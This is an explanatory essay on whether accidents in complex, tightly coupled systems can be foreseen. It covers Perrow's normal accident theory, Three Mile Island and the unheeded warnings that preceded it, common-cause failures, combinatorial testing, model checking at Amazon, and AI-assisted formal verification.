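# Interactive complexity and emergent behavior as limits on foreseeing hazards

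## What does normal accident theory claim about foreseeing failures?

Normal accident theory tries to explain why some technological systems have accidents that nobody anticipated. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and set it out in a 1984 book. He held that when the parts of a system interact in unplanned ways and leave no slack, small failures will eventually combine into an accident that no designer had foreseen. Engineers and other sociologists have argued about this ever since, partly because it bears on whether anyone can certify that a dangerous system is safe.

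Perrow (1999), in the updated edition of *Normal Accidents*, starts with a person who misses a job interview. As Psych Safety's summary *Normal Accidents* retells it, the person finds that the coffee pot has cracked, then locks the car keys inside the apartment. A friend has borrowed the spare key, the neighbor's car has a dead generator, the bus drivers are on strike, and taxis are scarce. Lifeclub's summary *Normal Accidents* sorts the mishaps by Perrow's kinds of failure: design (the self-locking door), equipment (the generator), operator (the forgotten keys), and environment (the strike). Each mishap was trivial and had a backup. Perrow attributes the missed interview to the way the mishaps connected, and nobody had thought of buses and generators as linked until both were out on the same morning.

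### Hazards, scenarios and completeness

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to a loss, such as being stranded before an interview or, in a nuclear plant, a reactor core left without cooling. A scenario is one particular path of events and conditions that brings the hazard about, such as the chain from coffee pot to bus strike. Hardly anybody would have written down that scenario the night before, even though anybody could have named the hazard. A list of every scenario as odd as that one would have no obvious end.

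Engineers use hazard analysis to search systematically, in advance, for hazards and the scenarios that lead to them. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It usually relies on a completeness claim, the claim that the analysis has found every hazard or scenario that matters.

A safety case can fail for reasons other than complexity. The British judge Charles Haddon-Cave led the official review into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. In *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the Nimrod safety case described the aircraft as safe and missed obvious risks, and he listed "prior assumptions of safety" among the faults of the whole military regime. Perrow asks the harder question of whether a completeness claim can be true even when competent people have done the work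 carefully.

A panel for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had already taken up that question while reviewing the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which had estimated the odds of reactor accidents with event trees and fault trees. Event trees branch forward from an initial failure, and fault trees branch back from a failed system to its possible causes. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) found it "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense" when building such trees. They thought this mattered less than whether analysts could show with reasonable assurance that they had left out only small contributions. They called a contribution significant if it changed the overall risk by a factor of two or more.

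The panel also distinguished several questions covered by the word "complete": whether the team had enough engineering insight to write down every significant sequence, whether it stopped calculating too soon, whether the method misses failures at several points at once, and whether reactors are too complex for the estimates to be useful. Members disagreed on the last question. Some thought that unidentified sequences could multiply the estimated risk by a small factor at most, while others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". The panel delivered its report less than seven months before the Three Mile Island accident.

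### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Interactive complexity is Perrow's term for the potential of parts to interact in ways that operators cannot see or cannot quickly understand. Either nobody planned the interaction, or a designer intended it but it happens so rarely that everyone has forgotten it. The opposite is a linear interaction, which people expect or can at least see coming. For example, a crane operator whose load is about to drop on a boiler knows what will happen next.

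A system's interactive complexity has little to do with its sophistication. Perrow classifies F-16 fighter production as linear and universities as complex. Complexity is also a matter of degree, since the great majority of interactions are linear even in the most complex systems.

Perrow's account of the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* shows how a minor mishap can become a serious accident. The ship grazed a submerged wreck near New Orleans that some charts had misplaced and shown as deeper than it was. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped in, thinned in the heat, and reached the packing around a shaft that ran through to the engine room, where it evaporated into an explosive gas that a spark ignited. The crew's water hoses spread the burning oil. Later a trained fire party opened a door, met a series of explosions and retreated, thinking that the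 oil was still giving off explosive gas. The explosions actually came from three small "empty" gas tanks stored just inside the door, which had burst in the heat. Any marine engineer could have named flammable vapor in an engine room as a hazard, but the path through the wreck, the pump room and the shaft packing would have been much harder to foresee.

Tight coupling means there is no slack, so a change in one part quickly affects others. Processes cannot wait, steps have to run in a fixed order, only one method achieves the goal, and there are few spare supplies or people. When a part breaks in a loosely coupled system, somebody can often improvise a substitute, but in a tightly coupled one, Perrow writes, the buffers and substitutes "must be thought of in advance". Designers have therefore probably not provided for failures they didn't imagine.

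### The chart

Perrow plotted these two properties on a chart, with interactions running from linear on the left to complex on the right, and coupling from loose at the bottom to tight at the top. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* explains some of the placements. A nuclear plant is at the top right, where interactions are complex, coupling is tight, and Perrow expects trouble. A dam is at the top left because the failure of one part brings down others and perhaps nobody can stop it, but everybody understands what is happening. A university is at the bottom right because it is full of unexpected interactions, but another dean can fill in for an absent one, and a mistaken decision can be delayed or reversed. Assembly-line production is at the bottom left because a failure in the middle of the line will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end.

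Placing systems on Perrow's chart takes judgment, and informed people disagree about where some belong. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, a largely sympathetic treatment of the theory, Downer (2010) calls assembly lines tightly coupled because one stoppage halts the whole line. Perrow conceded that he might have inferred some placements from a rough idea of how often each kind of system has accidents, which would make it circular to predict accidents from the chart. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, quote that admission and add the engineering objection that the chart leaves out the hazard. A bakery transforms materials, as a chemical plant does, but it would stay safe from explosions however complex its workings were.

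Perrow also once publicly misjudged coupling. The 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* has a postscript on the Y2K problem, the fear that software that stored years as two digits would fail at the turn of the millennium. According to Princeton University Press's page for the book, he considered it the "quintessential 'Normal Accident'" of the time. Many systems did fail, but separately. Perrow gave much of the credit to earlier repairs and granted that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought.

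### The argument

A system accident, or normal accident, is caused by several failures interacting in a way nobody anticipated. "Normal" refers to a property of the system, not to how often such accidents happen: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." In a component failure accident, one failure leads to others along links that people already understood. Perrow regards component failure accidents as preventable and vastly more common. He did not count Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl or the Exxon Valdez as system accidents, because people at all levels had made large, avoidable mistakes. That leaves Three Mile Island as his main example, and few of the famous disasters since then qualify.

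The line between component failures and unexpected interactions is less firm than it looks. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a commentary on an aviation case, points out that the interface between two parts can itself count as a part. An unexpected interaction between the two parts is then also a component failure.

With those terms in place, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Parts, procedures and people will sometimes fail.
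2. In an interactively complex system, some of these failures will meet in combinations that no designer, procedure or training course had listed.
3. Operators will not understand such a combination while it unfolds, and tight coupling leaves them no time to work it out.
4. Added safety devices are parts too, so they bring further interactions with them.
5. Therefore some accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems will come unforeseen, however hard people try.

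To support the claim about unlisted combinations, Downer argues that where millions of parts allow billions of interactions, some billion-to-one coincidence is almost inevitable. The arithmetic is sound. If a billion independent combinations each have a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring in some period, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹), or about 63%. But most coincidences are harmless. The argument holds only if many combinations get past the safeguards and end in a hazard, and there could be far fewer of those.

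On safety devices, Perrow draws on E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who was writing about common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several parts that engineers had assumed would fail independently. Hagen complained that every proposed fix meant more components and more complexity. This is good evidence that safety devices create new interactions. Whether they create more danger than they remove is a separate question, and Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, accepts that backups and training do help to prevent accidents. (Leveson and colleagues object that redundancy is only one way to make a system safe, and among the least effective.)

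Perrow thought better management could not make such a system safe, because tight coupling and complexity require opposite kinds of control. Tight coupling requires central control, since events move fast and only those at the top can see the whole system, while complexity requires operators on the spot who are free to act on what they find. He saw no clear way to have both without massive redesign.

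The theory's conclusion that accidents are inevitable applies to a design as it stands, not to a whole industry forever, because redesign can make a system more linear or less tightly coupled. Perrow's own examples include air traffic control, which became less tightly coupled as separation rules and narrow routes came in, and the jet engine, which is more linear than the piston engine it replaced.

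Perrow wanted societies to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, because he thought redesign would not be enough, and to redesign or regulate other risky systems. The *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*'s 1985 review of his book notes that this argument depends not only on accidents being inevitable but also on how many people the worst accident could harm and who they are, including bystanders and future generations. The argument also requires comparing the technology with whatever would replace it, and Perrow wavered on that comparison. At 81 he told IEEE Spectrum that nuclear plants could be made safer than he had thought and that he had come to fear global warming more. By 2012, in *Getting to Catastrophe*, he was again writing that existing nuclear plants should be closed.

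### Three meanings of "unforeseeable"

Perrow's conclusion is about foreseeing accident scenarios, not hazards. The hazard at Three Mile Island, a core melt, was already widely recognized, and the Reactor Safety Study had been largely an attempt to estimate its likelihood. But even for scenarios, people use "unforeseeable" in at least three senses, and the evidence bears differently on each.

Downer makes the strongest claim, that normal accidents are impossible to predict "in principle as well as in practice" because the small faults that contribute to them look just like the countless harmless ones in any working system. This resemblance is a good reason to doubt that anyone could pick out the fatal faults by watching for them, but a much weaker reason to think that nobody could have derived the combination from the design drawings. An analyst can work out what would happen if a valve stuck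 while an indicator gave a false reading, even if neither fault stands out. Showing that prediction is impossible in principle would take a formal result about what analysts can compute or know, which accident histories cannot provide.

A more modest claim is that there are too many scenarios to examine. Much of Perrow's 1981 article is best read this way. He wrote that it is "not feasible" to anticipate all eventualities and that the number of possible multiple-cause accidents is "nearly limitless". Lewis and colleagues likewise wrote of an "impossibly large number of accident sequences", from which the study team had isolated the few they thought important. The relevant evidence for this claim is the number of scenarios and the available computing power, since better tools let people examine more combinations.

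Another possibility is that somebody foresaw the accident and nobody acted. The British sociologist Barry Turner, who studied disasters in the 1970s, repeatedly found unheeded warnings before them and called such accidents failures of foresight. Memos and inspection reports can settle whether this happened in a particular case. A single memo that described the accident in advance also shows that it could, in principle, be foreseen, but not how many other scenarios went unexamined.

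Perrow is not consistent about warnings. He denied that Fukushima was a normal accident partly because the plant's owner admitted to having ignored warnings of earthquakes and tsunamis. Yet his 1981 article calls the Three Mile Island accident unforeseeable while describing written warnings that preceded it. He argues that warnings are too numerous to be useful. American utilities were sending the regulator some 2,000 event reports a year, and people could tell which ones mattered only in hindsight. This argument is plausible when the warning was vague and one of thousands, but it becomes less plausible the more exactly the warning described what later happened.

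## Could the Three Mile Island accident have been foreseen?

The warnings before the Three Mile Island accident were unusually specific. Judging how closely they matched the accident requires some knowledge of how the reactor worked.

The damaged unit, TMI-2, was a pressurized water reactor built by Babcock & Wilcox. In this design, water circulates through the core under enough pressure to keep it liquid. This water carries heat to steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water, called feedwater. The steam drives a turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, which holds water with steam above it, controls the pressure in the reactor's own loop. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the core, so they judged whether the reactor had enough water by the level in the pressurizer.

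### The accident

Early on March 28, 1979, a crew was clearing clogged resin from a polisher, a machine that removes minerals from the feedwater. Water had leaked through a faulty valve into the air lines that worked the polishers' valves, as it had at least twice before. This probably made the polishers' valves close. The feedwater pumps stopped at 36 seconds past 4 a.m., and the turbine shut down automatically.

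With less heat being carried away, the reactor's water warmed and expanded. A relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened, as designed, and let out steam and water. Eight seconds into the accident, the control rods dropped and stopped the nuclear reaction, but radioactive decay still produced about 6 percent of the earlier heat, so the core still needed cooling. Three emergency feedwater pumps started. An operator saw that they were running but did not notice that a valve was closed on each of the two lines they fed. Each valve had a warning light, but a yellow maintenance tag covered one of them. Workers had closed both valves for a test two days earlier, and investigators could not determine whether they had reopened them. An operator opened the valves after eight minutes. The delay had no significant effect on the outcome, but it distracted the crew.

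The relief valve mattered much more. It should have closed again after 13 seconds, but it stuck open. A panel light led the operators to believe that it had shut, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. Cooling water escaped through the valve for 2 hours and 22 minutes. The reactor lost more than a third of its water in the first 100 minutes through the valve and a drain line that the operators opened.

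Two minutes into the accident, falling pressure automatically started the high-pressure injection pumps, which poured about 1,000 gallons a minute into the reactor. The pressurizer level kept rising. Instructors had taught the operators never to let the system "go solid", meaning fill completely with water, because pressure then becomes hard to control and equipment may be damaged. So about two and a half minutes later the operator Edward Frederick shut off one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the core would not have been damaged if the operators had left injection running, even with the relief valve stuck open.

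The pressurizer level misled the operators because the water in the reactor had begun to boil. Steam bubbles pushed water out of the reactor and up into the pressurizer, so the gauge read high while the core was losing the water that covered it.

Other readings pointed to a leak. The drain pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F, and one plant procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve. But a valve there had been leaking before the accident, and the shift supervisor was used to readings of about 200°F. He remembered seeing about 230°F that morning and attributed it to leftover heat. More than 100 alarms went off, and the printer that logged them fell more than an hour and a half behind. At 6:22 a.m. the crew closed a backup valve called the block valve, which stopped the leak. Frederick said both that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing it and that the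 crew could think of nothing else to try.

Nearly another hour passed before the operators restored strong injection of cooling water. By then as much as two-thirds of the core had been uncovered. The President's Commission estimated that the metal cladding had failed on about 90 percent of the fuel rods, although the plant retained almost all the radioactive iodine that escaped from the fuel.

### Perrow's reading

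Babcock & Wilcox argued two months later that one valve had failed and that the operators had turned a trivial event into an accident by not following procedure. Perrow, who had written a paper on the organizational side of the accident for the President's Commission, rejected that account, counting many equipment failures and at least one major design error. The polisher leak had probably started everything, but he considered the trigger "relatively insignificant" in a normal accident compared with how the failures interacted.

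At Three Mile Island, one fault often hid another. Weeks of leakage at the relief valve made a hot drain pipe look ordinary. Boiling in the core made it look as if the reactor had too much water when it had too little. Because some instruments really were faulty, the crew had reason to doubt correct readings too. Hydrogen from the overheated cladding burned in the containment building and raised the pressure there by 28 pounds per square inch. An operator recalled that "we kind of wrote it off" as a possible instrument malfunction.

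Perrow describes most of the operators' mistakes as "retrospective errors", decisions that became errors only once somebody understood the accident. The operators had to decide whether to cut injection before they could know what kind of leak they had, and a Babcock & Wilcox engineer agreed in testimony. Their training covered accidents that designers had anticipated, generally with one main cause. One supervisor said that the crew knew they were seeing something different but based each decision on something familiar. For instance, they could attribute the low pressure to a sudden flow of cold feedwater, which can make the reactor's water contract.

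He makes a similar argument about warnings, most of which are not followed by an accident. After an accident, investigators search the wreckage "until they find what can pass for an unheeded warning". He calls the warnings of a normal accident "socially constructed" because people pick them out of the noise once they know the outcome. Babcock & Wilcox later compiled a log of the accident, accurate to a tenth of a second, that separated the important readings from the rest, but nobody in the control room had anything like it.

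This is persuasive for the readings on the panel, but it is harder to apply to documents in which engineers described, before the accident, what would happen and why.

### The warnings on paper

Relief valves of this kind had already failed at least 11 times at other plants and once at TMI-2. Before that earlier TMI-2 failure, the control room operators had no easy way to tell whether the valve was open. The utility responded to the failure with a cheap fix, the misleading light that showed only the signal. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* cites the President's Commission's criticism that the industry treated learning from other plants' experience as a peripheral activity.

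The closest precedent came on September 24, 1977, at the Davis-Besse plant near Toledo, Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. A relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators cut back injection. They closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. The plant was running at only 9 percent of full power, and the core was undamaged.

Babcock & Wilcox sent an engineer named Kelley to investigate. When he returned, he gave a seminar on the danger of cutting injection too early and wrote a memo proposing that the firm warn every plant with this equipment. His superior, Dunn, circulated the warning. According to an internal memo that the President's Commission quotes, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that a reactor at full power would have suffered an uncovered core and perhaps damaged fuel.

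Only one engineer answered Dunn, and he had misunderstood the point. The training department replied that operators already had instructions not to cut injection during a leak, although the Davis-Besse operators had just cut it. Another manager, Novack, then sent the memo to the customer service division, where Karrasch was responsible for it. That division dealt with anything that might interrupt a plant's service, including a reactor going solid. Kelley and Dunn were worried about core damage, which was far worse.

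Novack kept calling for an answer. Months later, one of the engineers' colleagues met Karrasch at a water cooler and asked about the memo. Karrasch replied, in effect, that there was no problem. The colleague could not tell whether he meant that the system would not go solid or that the core would not be uncovered, and did not pursue it. Babcock & Wilcox sent the warning to all the plants only after the Three Mile Island accident.

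Separately, Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility considering buying a similar reactor, had analyzed what would happen after a leak. Injection would start, the pressurizer would fill while pressure fell in the reactor, and operators afraid of going solid would mistakenly cut the injection. The core could then suffer damage within minutes. His report reached the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in November 1977, and a reply acknowledged the problem, but the regulator did not pass the report on. Babcock & Wilcox received it in April 1978 and answered nine months later, two months before the accident, that it had already considered these matters. In January 1978, an official at the regulator had also pointed out that operators were likely to make this kind of mistake, but no utility heard about that either.

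The Reactor Safety Study, the risk estimate that Lewis and colleagues had reviewed, contained a broader warning. It had found that small leaks were much more likely than the large pipe breaks on which licensing reviews concentrated, and that they could have the same consequences. The President's Commission concluded from the study's figures that an accident like Three Mile Island "should have been expected" within the more than 400 reactor-years that American plants had by then operated. (A yearly chance of only 1 in 400 at each reactor would lead to an average of one such accident in 400 reactor-years.) This is evidence that analysts had foreseen the general kind of accident, but it does not show that the study had foreseen the misread gauge. Michelson's report is much better evidence that the misreading was foreseen.

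### Management failure or normal accident

Andrew Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, argues that the accident was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense. He writes that management failures readily explain it, as they explain many different disasters, and he emphasizes failures to communicate information. He also thinks that Perrow wanted to move blame away from the operators, and points out that blaming management does this equally well.

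The history of the Kelley-Dunn memo fits this explanation. Engineers at the manufacturer knew what had gone wrong at Davis-Besse and how they wanted operators to respond, but the organization had no reliable way to turn that knowledge into an instruction, or even to make sure the person answering the question had understood it.

Perrow had already criticized this kind of diagnosis in 1981, when he called failure of communication "the phlogiston of organizational problems". (Early chemists wrongly believed that burning things released a substance called phlogiston.) He sided with Karrasch, who had told the President's Commission that communication had not failed and that the memo had low priority beside other work, some of it forced on his office by new safety rules. Perrow thought the staff had done their job and that the priority they gave the memo was wrong only in retrospect. He also pointed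 out that the regulator had no reasonable system for analyzing the roughly 2,000 event reports filed each year.

The number of reports is a weak defense. Unlike routine event reports, Michelson's report and the Kelley-Dunn memo explained a mechanism and predicted a specific mistake, and their recipients included the people best able to warn the plants. Novack also kept asking about the memo, so it was not simply lost among the others. Perrow would have a better case if Babcock & Wilcox had been handling dozens of equally precise memos about accidents that never happened. That is possible, since investigators look for documents that match the accident. But he gives no count, and without one it is hard to say how unreasonable Karrasch's priorities were.

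His point about expert disagreement is stronger. The memo stalled partly because some Babcock & Wilcox experts feared that leaving injection on would make the system go solid, and at least one person at the regulator shared that fear. After the accident, the experts changed their minds and issued new instructions. These proved dangerous at another plant several months later, and the revision moved back toward the old ones. So even a prompt warning might have given operators poor advice. They would also have had to recognize, among all the alarms, that they were dealing with the kind of leak the warning covered.

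But people who disagree about what to do in a situation have already foreseen it. Some precautions also didn't require settling the argument about injection. The utility could have fitted a light that showed the valve's actual position, or repaired the leak that made the drain pipe's temperature readings useless. After the accident, Babcock & Wilcox arranged for the reactor to shut down whenever the turbine did, which made the plant less dependent on the relief valve.

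Perrow and Hopkins agree more about why the warnings failed than their conclusions suggest. Perrow, like Hopkins, described an industry whose organizations did not pass on what they knew. Each plant was tightly coupled internally but only loosely coupled to the manufacturer, the regulator and the other plants, and loose coupling "muffles warnings". He doubted that tighter links would help, because they would overwhelm everyone with signals. Hopkins's explanation suggests that managers could have corrected the failure. The record supports Hopkins on this particular warning, since a single letter to the utilities would not have overwhelmed anyone with signals.

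### The three meanings of "unforeseeable"

Michelson's report is strong evidence that this accident could have been foreseen, at least in principle. His analysis did not include the polisher leak, the closed feedwater valves or the maintenance tag, and there is no sign that anyone had predicted the whole combination. But the core could have been damaged without all of those failures. The essential sequence was a leak at the top of the pressurizer, a rise in the pressurizer's water level, and the operators' decision to cut injection. The other failures made the problem harder to diagnose, and they may explain why the diagnosis took more than two hours. They do not explain the decision to cut injection, which the Davis-Besse operators had also made.

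Engineers at two organizations had examined this scenario before the accident, so it is a poor example of one missed because there were too many to examine. The regulator had the Reactor Safety Study's finding about small leaks but still focused mostly on large ones. Making better use of existing analyses would have helped more than listing more scenarios.

The evidence fits a failure by the manufacturer and the regulator to act on foresight much better than it fits an unforeseeable accident. This judgment does not apply to the men in the control room. George Kunder, the plant's technical superintendent, arrived at about 4:45 a.m. and found the pressurizer level very high and the pressure low, which he had never seen together. The control room crew had not met this combination of events either, in the plant or in simulator training, and nobody had sent them the memo that described it.

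## How many combinations of failures must an analyst consider?

Perrow called the number of possible multiple-cause accidents "nearly limitless", but for a system of known size, anyone can count the combinations.

Suppose a system has 100 components, each of which either works or has failed. There are 4,950 possible pairs of failures (100 × 99 / 2), 161,700 triples, and about 3.9 million sets of four. An analyst who spent a minute on each could check the pairs in about two working weeks, but the sets of four would take seven and a half years of nonstop work. Altogether, the components can be in 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would take 40 trillion years.

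This count leaves out order and timing. Four failures can occur in 24 orders, so the sets of four become 94 million sequences, and the outcome may also depend on whether the failures come seconds or hours apart.

If components fail independently, analysts have good reason to ignore most of these combinations. Suppose that each component has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being out of action at a given moment. The expected number of failed pairs is then 4,950 × 10⁻⁶, or about 0.005. For triples it is about 0.00016, and for sets of four about 0.000004. Each extra failure multiplies the number of combinations by a few dozen but makes each combination 1,000 times less likely. An analyst who stopped at triples would seem to leave out very little, which is the standard Lewis and colleagues had proposed for reactor studies. This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that failures are independent.

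### When failures share a cause

Suppose a reactor has two shutdown channels, either of which can shut it down alone, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If they fail independently, both will fail together once in a million demands. But suppose a tenth of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a flood or a maintenance mistake. That shared cause alone would defeat both channels once in 10,000 demands (0.1 × 0.001), 100 times as often as the independent estimate. Adding a third channel would improve the independent estimate to one in a billion, but if the shared cause disabled all three, the true figure would stay near one in 10,000.

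At Three Mile Island, a single test had closed the valves on both emergency feedwater lines. Knight and Leveson report in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* that an aircraft crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

Their 1986 experiment tested for the same problem in software. Identical copies of a program contain identical mistakes, so engineers had proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams each write their own version of a program and a majority vote decides the output. The engineers hoped that the versions would fail independently of one another.

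Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked independently, using the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million more random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program they had good reason to trust.

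Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and only four failed on more than one test in 1,000. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million tests. Instead, this happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand afterwards. Several programs tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking only for an angle of zero, although an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the programs' limited precision. The shared mistakes occurred at both universities, so a shared teacher doesn't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people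 make mistakes in the same places.

Redundancy still helped a good deal. Their counts imply that an average program failed on about 700 of the million tests, while at least two programs in a randomly chosen trio failed together on about 37. Voting would therefore have cut failures by a factor of roughly 19, compared with more than 600 if the programs had failed independently. The programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result held for all software. But a safety case that multiplies failure rates needs better evidence of independence than the fact that different people built the parts. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that cheap AI-written code has revived experiments with many versions, which makes it important to know whether different AI models make the same mistakes.

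### Evidence that few combinations matter

Most possible combinations of conditions may never cause a failure. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) uses records of software failures to estimate how many conditions it usually takes to cause one. For example, if a microwave oven's controller fails only when the power is high and the timer is at 20 minutes, the failure takes two conditions.

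| Software | Evidence | Conditions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 109 recalls over 15 years | One or two in 97% of cases, never more than four |
| Mozilla browser and Apache web server | Bug databases | One or two in more than 70% of cases, never more than six |
| NASA scientific data system | 329 error reports from development and testing | Never more than six |
| NASA spacecraft planner | Tests of all pairs of inputs | Pairs exposed over 80% of bugs in two classes, but only about half in two others |

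Some famous failures needed only one condition. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost because it flew with a higher horizontal velocity than Ariane 4, and its software could not convert the larger number. Kuhn and colleagues also mention a contrasting case, the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft, whose software deadlocked after a complex series of events.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Kuhn worked, now calls this pattern the interaction rule. If it holds, testers need far fewer tests than there are combinations of settings. A device with 20 inputs and 10 possible values for each has 10²⁰ combinations. But each test sets all 20 inputs, so it covers one combination of values for each of the 4,845 possible sets of four inputs. About 20,000 well-chosen tests can therefore cover every combination of values for every set of four inputs.

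This shortcut works much better for settings than for broken parts. A test that disabled half the components would cover a huge number of failure combinations, but the system would probably stop, so nobody would learn much about any of them.

Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, studied systems closer to the ones Perrow had in mind. They randomly sampled 198 serious failures that users had reported in five widely used programs for storing and processing data across many computers. About 77% of the failures needed more than one triggering event, but 90% needed no more than three, and 98% could occur on three computers or fewer. The order of events mattered in 88% of the failures that needed more than one. Most of the sequences were short but still hard to find because each event might have to involve a particular block of data at a particular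 point.

In 48 of the cases, all or most users lost access or data. Of these catastrophic failures, 92% happened because the software detected a survivable error and then handled it badly. About a third of the 48 involved trivial mistakes, such as an error handler that did nothing or one that contained only a note to finish it later. One such unfinished handler caused the failure of a cluster of 4,000 machines. In another 23%, any test that ran the faulty handler would have exposed the mistake.

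This is encouraging because a tester can cause an error directly and check whether its handler works, without finding the rare chain of events that would normally lead there. Yuan and colleagues thought this might work better than injecting faults at random. Still, 34% of the catastrophic failures involved complex bugs that developers had not anticipated. In one, a computer with faulty memory reported that almost every block of data it read was corrupt. The central server acted on these reports and marked good data as permanently lost for everybody.

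Both studies count only failures that had already happened and that someone had explained. Kuhn and colleagues' medical figures leave out 233 other recalls of software-controlled devices because the reports contained too little information, and Yuan and colleagues sampled only failures that developers had confirmed and resolved. Failures that need ten conditions would be rare and hard to diagnose, so the databases would contain few of them even if the software could fail in many such ways. NIST's early summary, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, called the data "certainly not conclusive".

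Some evidence avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on which failures happened to occur in use. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, several studies found that tests covering all combinations of four to six values caught every fault that exhaustive testing did. But people can test only fairly simple software exhaustively, which is probably where complicated interactions are least likely.

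### Searching every state of a model

Failure records cannot rule out a long, rare sequence of events, but a model checker sometimes can. An engineer writes a simplified model of a design, including the steps that can change its state (messages, crashes, repairs), and a property that must always hold, such as "no saved data is lost". The engineer does not have to list the scenarios that might break the property, because the checker searches for them. It starts from the initial state and finds every state reachable in one step, then every new state reachable from those, and so on. It stops when it finds no new states or when one breaks the property, in which case it prints the steps that led there.

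*Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) describes how Rath used this method on DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centers. He had already tested the code on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages, and had written informal proofs that the design was correct. He then wrote a 939-line model and ran the checker on ten machines. The checker found that DynamoDB could lose data if a particular series of failures and recoveries was interleaved with other processing. Design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed this bug, which took at least 35 steps to reach.

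The trace is consistent with the interaction rule, because its 35 steps include recoveries and ordinary processing as well as failures. But it shows that counting conditions can leave out a lot when order matters. Even with only two possible next steps at each point, there would be 2³⁵ sequences of that length, or about 34 billion. The checker doesn't have to explore each one separately, because many sequences lead to the same state, which it examines only once.

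Newcombe and colleagues add that such a sequence cannot be dismissed as improbable, since Amazon had seen many combinations at least as complicated. Its storage service S3 regularly handled 1.1 million requests a second. At that rate, something that happens once in a trillion requests happens about every ten days.

Another Amazon team already knew about a subtle bug and had designed and reviewed a fix. The checker found the original bug in a few seconds, then found that the same failure could still occur by another path with the fix in place, so the team needed a second, stronger fix. This is good evidence against the view that people can never find such combinations in advance. Perrow wrote in 1981, when there was little prospect of a machine searching a design like this.

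The search, however, covers only the model, not the running system. Newcombe and colleagues told engineers who asked that they couldn't know whether the code matched the verified design. The models also left out a problem that can occur without a bug. A brief slowdown makes customers' computers give up waiting and resend their requests, which adds load and slows the service further. In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Brooker and Desai (2025) describe overloads that outlast their trigger as a major cause of cloud outages. Amazon now studies these overloads with simulations, but Brooker and Desai write that tools for understanding such behavior are still at an early stage.

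### Proofs written by AI

A model checker usually needs a small model because it visits states one at a time. A proof can cover all states at once by showing that a property holds at the start and that no step can break it. No general method can settle such questions for every program, but people can often prove the property for a particular one.

Such proofs used to take so much expert labor that they were worth doing for only a few systems. AI has quickly changed this. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) collected 849 proof tasks from eight verified software systems to test language models. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reported a method that completed up to 77.6% of the proofs it attempted for seL4, a verified operating system kernel (the core program that controls the hardware).

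By September 2026, Kaashoek and Zeldovich had used AI agents to verify the entire kernel of xv6, a teaching system with 6,657 lines of code (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026). The proof took 102 days and has about 1.6 million lines. The agents wrote most of them, and other tools generated the rest. The proof covers every way the work of eight processors can interleave, and a loss of power at any moment. The researchers still had to design most of the abstractions themselves, because the agents were bad at it.

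The work exposed 13 bugs, including one that closely fits Perrow's description of an unexpected interaction. Two parts of the kernel wrote to the same output port, and each first checked that there was room. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could prove each part correct separately, but the proof failed for the two together, because either part could fill the space just after the other had checked it. In another bug, xv6 never turned on a memory feature that, according to the processor's specification, starts switched off. Nobody had noticed, because the emulator on which people had tested xv6 starts with the feature on.

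One bug was in the standard model of the hardware, which allowed one processor to restore a memory entry that another had just deleted. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found it because they could not finish part of the proof. They might have missed an error if the model had instead left out something dangerous that real hardware does, because that would have made the proof easier. They compared their model with an emulator, a physical board and a simulated chip, but such tests cannot cover every case.

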